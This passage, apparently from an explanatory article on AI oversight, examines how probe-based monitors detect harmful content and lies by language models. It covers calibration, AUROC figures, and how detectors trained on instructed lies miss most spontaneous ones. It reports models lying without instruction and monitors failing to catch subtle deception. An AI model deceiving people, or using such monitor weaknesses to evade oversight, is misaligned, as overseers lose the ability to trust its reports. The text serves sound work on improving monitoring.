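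At this setting the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. When the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1% of conversations, the probe detected 65.0%. More than a quarter of the harmful chunks therefore scored between the two thresholds.

The 5% limit held fairly well on test data from the same mix of sources, where the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. The rate varied much more between individual sources. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 19.3% of the harmless conversations from one outside supplier of security tests. The second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Even so, the rate for a single source could differ from 5% by a large factor in either direction.

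The same work gives some evidence that accumulating weak signals helps. The probe has a small memory that it updates at each token, so earlier text can affect later scores. Alfano and colleagues compared it with a probe that scores each token separately, using AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10% and rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. The probe with memory scored 0.884 on chunks, compared with 0.835 for the other probe, and 0.950 on whole conversations, compared with 0.939, so memory mainly helped to locate the harm.

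### Prompted and spontaneous lies

A threshold calibrated well on honest cases can still miss the lies that matter if the detector was trained on a different kind of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues separated lies that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were instructed to tell from lies they told without instruction. Each prompt gave the model a role and some embarrassing information, such as a security breach, and a user then asked about it.

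The researchers paired each deceptive response with a truthful one to the same prompt and measured how often the detector scored the deceptive one higher. It did so in 90% to 100% of pairs when the deception was prompted and 53% to 72% when it was spontaneous. Guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

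The overall AUROC of 0.98 for the larger model did not reveal the problem, because only 122 of its 2,928 deceptive test responses (about 4%) were spontaneous. A detector that ranked the other 96% perfectly and the spontaneous ones at random would still score 0.98.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the spontaneous lies, but mostly because it would flag more responses of every kind. In two published examples from the smaller model, the deceptive responses scored 0.10 and 0.16, and the truthful responses to the same prompts scored 0.21 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.15 would catch one of the two lies and flag both truthful responses. When the paired score is near 0.5, deceptive and truthful responses score too similarly for a threshold to separate them well.

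The best result, 0.72, is a little better. If we treat it as an ordinary AUROC and assume the scores for lies and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 60% of the lies would mean a false-positive rate of about 28%. In the example with a million steps, that is roughly 284,000 false alarms. The real figure could be higher, because a monitor has to use one threshold for all prompts, while the paired score compares responses to the same prompt.

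The model's activations contained much of the information needed to detect spontaneous lies, but probes trained on instructed lies picked up only part of it. Luikham's probes for Llama-3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.981 on spontaneous lies when trained on such lies, and 0.918 at best when trained on instructed ones. If the probe scores for lies and honest responses follow normal distributions with equal variance, those AUROCs correspond to detection rates of about 73% and 36% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

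But the two studies used different lies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't see their result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. In one example, both responses told a religious leader that explosives had passed through the shipping system undetected, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09. The response labelled deceptive probably shouldn't count as a lie. A language model assigned the labels, which matched human judgments 86% of the time.

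The low scores could therefore mean that the probe was trained on the wrong examples, that the labels don't mark real lies, or that the activations don't contain the needed information. Training a new probe on some of these spontaneous lies and testing it on others would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe did much better, the original probe was at fault; otherwise, people would need to check the labels before concluding that the activations lack the information. Because most of the paired scores are so low, changing the threshold looks like the least promising remedy.

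### What a monitor's report should state

A report of "no deception detected" should include the score, so that readers can see whether it was close to the threshold. Reviewers can also compare the score with a lower threshold later if they have time to check more cases. The report should give the threshold, the false-positive rate it was meant to produce, and the rate it actually produced on separate cases. If there were too few honest examples to set a threshold, the report should state that instead of listing zero alarms.

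The pooling rule belongs there too, along with the unit it scores (a step, a response or a conversation). *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows how much the pooling rule can matter. It kept a set of dictionary features fixed, changed how their scores were combined over a document, and recalibrated the cut-off to a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With one type of dictionary, recall fell by 31 percentage points for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another. But the features became better at rejecting documents that merely contained the usual cue words.

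The calibration data determine what the threshold means. A report should give the number of independent honest cases, their source, and how closely they resemble the conversations now being monitored. It should also give the detection rate for each kind of deception tested, since an average can hide a complete failure on a rare kind. Gao would add other items, including when the monitor reads the score relative to the action, how well a text-only monitor performs with the same information, and the consequences of false alarms.

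A useful entry for a conversation that raised no alarm might then read: "The highest step score was 2.9, below the alarm threshold of 3.5. The threshold was set to flag at most 1% of 400 honest coding conversations, and it flagged 1.4% of 1,000 later ones. In tests, the monitor detects 70% of instructed lies and 5% of spontaneous lies."
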